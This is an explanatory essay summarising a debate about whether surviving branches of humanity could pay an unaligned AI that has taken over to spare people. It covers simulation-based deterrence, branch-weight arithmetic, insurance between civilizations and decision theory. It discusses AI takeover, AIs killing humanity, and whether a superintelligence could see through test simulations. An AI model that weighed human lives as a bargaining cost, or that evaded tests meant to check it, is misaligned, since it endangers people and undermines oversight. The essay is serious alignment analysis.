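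Suppose an unaligned AI takes over a real branch. It knows that people elsewhere may be running such tests, and it can't rule out being in one. If it spares humanity, it will give up one planet if its world is real but receive ten if it is in a simulation. Matolcsi made up the number ten and expects the survivors to adjust it.

Soares had criticized weaker schemes of this kind in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), the essay that prompted interstice's question about neighbouring branches. Soares argued that an AI that wants paperclips will make a deal only if it expects to end up with more paperclips. It feels no goodwill towards its makers, and it will cheat anyone who rewards it regardless of what it does, just as it would cheat a rock with "cooperate" written on it. Much of the essay is about people who ask for half the universe or threaten to punish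 the AI. Matolcsi asks for one planet, offers more than that in return, and rewards only the AIs that do their part.

Soares replied that the simulations themselves contribute nothing. If one branch in a billion survives, and the survivors in each run a trillion simulations, simulated AIs outnumber real ones by a thousand to one, by weight. But an AI that wants to maximize paperclips across all branches doesn't care how many copies of it there are. It compares the planet it would give up in the doomed branches with what the survivors would give it in return, and the Survivors' branches have only a billionth of the total weight. Matolcsi accepted this for an ideally rational AI, but he still wanted to run the simulations because the first AI to take over might reason less carefully and be more swayed by the number of simulations.

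### What the survivors can afford

Suppose sparing people costs each AI a share $c$ of its universe, and the survivors spend a share $f$ of theirs on what the AIs want. An AI that values resources in proportion to branch weight gains from the deal if

$$w f > (1-w)\,c, \qquad\text{so the price is}\qquad \frac{f}{c} > \frac{1-w}{w}.$$

If $w$ is 1/10, the survivors must give a little more than nine planets for each planet they save, so an offer of ten is enough. If $w$ is $2^{-75}$, they must give about $2^{75}$, or $4 \times 10^{22}$, stars for each star they save. That is roughly the number of stars within their reach, so giving up all of them would save about one star for the doomed branches. Soares's figure of 75 bits refers to this threshold.

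However, an AI might lose more from delay than from giving up a star. Its quickest way to expand into space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, and leaving people alive there would slow it down. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that a year's delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. Matolcsi estimates that the loss is at most one part in 100 million, allowing for aliens who might take some of the territory first. The table uses that upper figure.

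| Survival weight $w$ | Branch correlation if $w$ and $1-w$ are equally likely | Price of one star | Price of a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.64 | 9 stars | 1 part in 11 million of the survivors' universe |
| 1 in 50 | 0.92 | 49 stars | 1 part in 2 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.999996 | 1 million stars | 1 percent |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.9999999996 | 10 billion stars | 100 universes |
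| $2^{-75}$ | Almost exactly 1 | Every star they have | Far more than they have |

The second row describes the forecaster who gives even odds to $w$ being 0.02 or 0.98. She thinks the outcome is nearly settled, yet even in the bad case the survivors would have ample resources to help. Matolcsi notes that if the people alive today divided the universe equally, the shares of 80 of them would add up to one part in 100 million. If survivors had to give up 49 units for every unit the doomed branches received, about 4,000 people would have to contribute.

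The trade runs into problems long before $w$ falls to $2^{-75}$. If $w$ is 1 in 10 billion, the survivors can still buy a star with a tiny fraction of what they own, but they can't pay for a year's delay. They might have to settle for something cheaper, such as having the AI kill everyone but keep scans of their brains and revive them later. Matolcsi would also pay for that, but he would give only two planets because he wants people to stay physically alive.

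These estimates of what an AI would accept in exchange for a planet assume that it values each extra star as much as the last. An AI that mainly wants to survive might accept much less, since it has little use for another planet.

### Which survivors would pay

How much survivors would have to give up also depends on when their branches split from ours. Soares described a trade-off between survivors' willingness to help us and their resources for doing so. Branches that split shortly before the disaster contain nearly the same people, with the same friends and memories. Those people have strong reason to help, but if we are doomed, almost all of them are too. Branches that split much earlier may include more survivors, but those survivors are strangers to us. They could also help many other doomed populations, and may prefer the ones most like themselves.

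For example, suppose that the survival weight is $10^{-20}$ counting from five years ago, and 1 in 1,000 counting from a century ago. Survivors whose branches split from ours within the last five years would need 100 billion billion stars to save one. Survivors whose branches split off about a century ago would need only 999, but hardly anyone now alive would exist in their branches, and for every populated Earth of their own, 999 doomed ones would need help.

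As a compromise, Greenblatt considered branches that split about 35 years ago. People over 50 would exist on both sides of a split that recent, and might care about the other versions of themselves and their children. Greenblatt guessed that people would give up at least a tenth as much for these branches as for branches identical to their own. His argument from the value of safety work, if it holds, gave a survival weight of at least $5 \times 10^{-11}$ over that period. At that minimum, compensating for the loss of one star would take 20 billion stars, which the survivors could give up, but compensating for a year's delay would take 200 universes. So even if Greenblatt is right that $w$ is far above $2^{-75}$, it could still be too low to keep people alive on Earth.

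### Finding the right AI to pay

Survivors in a distant branch don't know which AI killed us. Soares pointed out that one AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, so the survivors could waste most of their resources on things that no real AI wants.

The large number of goals an AI might have doesn't by itself rule out payment. When one commenter imagined $2^{100}$ different AIs and calculated that no civilization could pay them all, Matolcsi replied that each group of survivors can use a quantum device to choose one AI at random and pay only that one. If an AI with a particular goal takes over in a share $q$ of the doomed weight, and survivors choose that goal in a share $q$ of the surviving weight, then $q$ appears on both sides of the inequality above and cancels.

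This works only if the survivors choose each goal about as often as it really occurs. Soares doubted that they could. He compared their task to studying a box of gas that began compressed into one corner. After the gas has spread out, it is easy to describe a plausible arrangement of the particles, but very hard to pick one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards. The survivors could likewise invent many plausible doomed Earths, but nearly all of them would have almost no weight in the actual quantum state.

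Each bit of excess uncertainty about which AIs to compensate halves the resources that reach a real one. Suppose that one branch in a billion survives, and that the survivors use a millionth of their universe for rescues. If they know exactly which AIs to compensate, each doomed branch gets the equivalent of $10^{-15}$ of a universe, or about 40 million stars. If they have 50 bits of excess uncertainty, that amount is divided by $2^{50}$, which leaves about 0.00000004 of a star. Soares thought 50 bits was a generous assumption and that 1,000 was quite possible.

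Matolcsi thought this was a mistake, because the AI is uncertain in the same way. Suppose species like ours keep control of AI in half of all branches, and each time they do, they run two simulations of a takeover. Simulated takeovers then outnumber real ones two to one, so a young AI that knows this should be two thirds confident that it is in a simulation. It can learn the strength of gravity on its planet and the name of the person who built it, but it doesn't know whether such details are more common in real branches than in simulations. As long as neither the simulated AI nor the real one can tell which it is, both have a reason to spare people, even if one wants corkscrews and the other wants paperclips.

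The two men argued about this until Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would decide. While they were privately working out the terms, Soares changed his mind and announced that his argument about the survivors' uncertainty had been "straightforwardly incorrect". The survivors could, for instance, watch real planets in their own part of space until some alien species was about to launch a dangerous AI, and use that AI as their test case. Even if the survivors were very uncertain about which AIs exist, AIs that couldn't tell simulation from reality should take the deal, because they would control more as a group.

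The commenter dxu objected that if most of the histories that survivors simulate happen nowhere in the real quantum state, a typical simulated AI should find itself in a world that physics would hardly ever produce. An ideal reasoner in a world with substantial quantum weight could therefore conclude that it was probably not in a simulation. dxu acknowledged that such a reasoner would have to notice differences that no real mind could detect, and wasn't sure how the argument applied to less capable reasoners.

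Soares agreed that fooling a superintelligence might be quite hard in practice, and that the survivors' purchasing power would then drop dramatically. But he thought they could still use real aliens, so he didn't withdraw his concession. dxu's objection is also weaker against a young AI, which is why Matolcsi requires the AI to commit early. But an AI too young to see through a simulation may also be too young to predict what the survivors would offer, and Greenblatt pointed out that the AI gives up the most by sparing people during and just after its takeover.

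### Insurance between civilizations

Greenblatt suggested looking for help beyond the human branches. In a simple example, three inhabited planets each have a 50 percent chance of losing control to AI, and the risks are independent. Before they know the outcomes, the inhabitants agree that any planet that succeeds will use up to a thousandth of its resources to pay the AIs on the other planets to spare people. The people on any one planet then die only if all three planets fail, so each population's risk of dying falls from 50 to 12.5 percent.

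Soares objected that failures would be correlated among a pool's members and that premiums would be high. The table shows the chance that every member fails if each has a 50 percent risk.

| Members | Independent risks | 2 or 98 percent of members survive, with even odds | All succeed or all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 47% | 50% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 6.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | Less than 1 in a billion | 50% |

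A large pool can withstand strong correlation that would ruin a small one. In the middle column, if only 2 percent of the members survive, each survivor has to rescue 49 others. If a rescue takes one part in 100 million of a member's resources, a member willing to use a thousandth of its resources could rescue 100,000. The pool fails only if the bad case leaves fewer than about one survivor in 100,000. Greenblatt's estimate of more than one in 1,000 would leave a wide margin, but the near-total correlation that Soares feared would not.

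They also disagreed about who would join the insurance pool. Greenblatt imagined that each civilization could find out, by thinking harder, whether its risk was 99.99999 percent or 0.0000001 percent. Until any of them does, each puts its risk at 50 percent, and all would gain from insuring each other. Soares answered that the safer civilizations will do the thinking first. People don't share a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a tumour the size of a grapefruit, so the smoker has to rely on charity. Greenblatt replied that the smoker would have wanted to join at age ten, before he started smoking.

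Under updateless decision theory, which Greenblatt had in mind, an agent should keep a bargain it would have made before learning that it was one of the lucky ones. Soares accepts much of this reasoning, and he expects competent civilizations to pay for branches of their own history that went wrong. But he thinks an insurance contract that a civilization must sign without considering its own competence is like an offer that is void if the customer reads the fine print. A competent civilization would be suspicious, and could probably find better uses for the money.

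The commenter JamesFaville went further than Greenblatt and argued that agents might trade even with partners who turn out not to exist. If it is a logical fact that alignment is too hard for us, no branch contains the aligned AI that was supposed to compensate the other side. But an AI that chooses its policy before working out that fact might still give us perhaps a 15 percent chance of having succeeded, and trade with us on that basis. The terms would depend on that original credence, and $2^{-75}$ would be irrelevant. JamesFaville gave a 30 percent chance that some kind of insurance would largely save humanity after a takeover, if nothing requiring fewer resources did. Trade with partners who may not exist is much more speculative than trade between real branches, since it requires an AI to give up real resources for compensation that it may later be able to prove never arrives.

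### What branch correlation decides

Branch correlation matters most for rescue by people like us. If nearly all recent branches share one outcome, the people most willing to save us are rarely alive to do it. Even so, neither a correlation of 0.92 nor one of 0.999 is an obstacle. Rescue depends on how much branch weight survives in the bad case, and someone can be very confident that the outcome is overdetermined without knowing whether that weight is $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-60}$.

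The insurance pool depends on the correlation between civilizations' failures, which can be quite different from the correlation between human branches. If humanity fails because of its own institutions, nearly all our recent branches may fail with us while many alien species do well. If it fails because alignment is extremely hard for everyone, the aliens fail too. Soares also thinks any rescue is more likely to come from aliens near enough to meet the AI, who might buy stored copies of human minds from it for their own reasons. This could happen even if every human branch were doomed, though he warns that the result might be strange rather than pleasant.

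Another objection, which doesn't depend on how branches are correlated, is that survivors may not want to pay. Soares guessed that one large flourishing universe is worth more than two half-sized ones, which would make the trade bad for people who want as much good as possible. Matolcsi answered that many people don't want their friends and their friends' children to die, and he promised to contribute if he lives to see a good future. Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that such promises would bind anyone, since an adult doesn't feel obliged to spend his money on comic books just because he vowed to as a child. Matolcsi thought the adult probably would keep the promise if it cost him only one part in 100 million of his wealth.

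The AI may not cooperate either. Matolcsi admits that the AI might dismiss the idea of simulators, as many smart people do, or kill billions in its hurry to take over before a rival does. Oliver Habryka added that while an AI waits for the sake of the people on Earth, someone may build another AI that threatens it, so it could lose much more by sparing us than the value of a year's delay.

Habryka also argued that none of this should change what people do now. Trade lets survivors use their resources in more places, but it doesn't increase the share of branches in which humanity survives. Anyone who hopes for a rescue therefore has the same reason as everyone else to raise the survival weight, because human survivors can carry out rescues only with resources from the branches where they survive.
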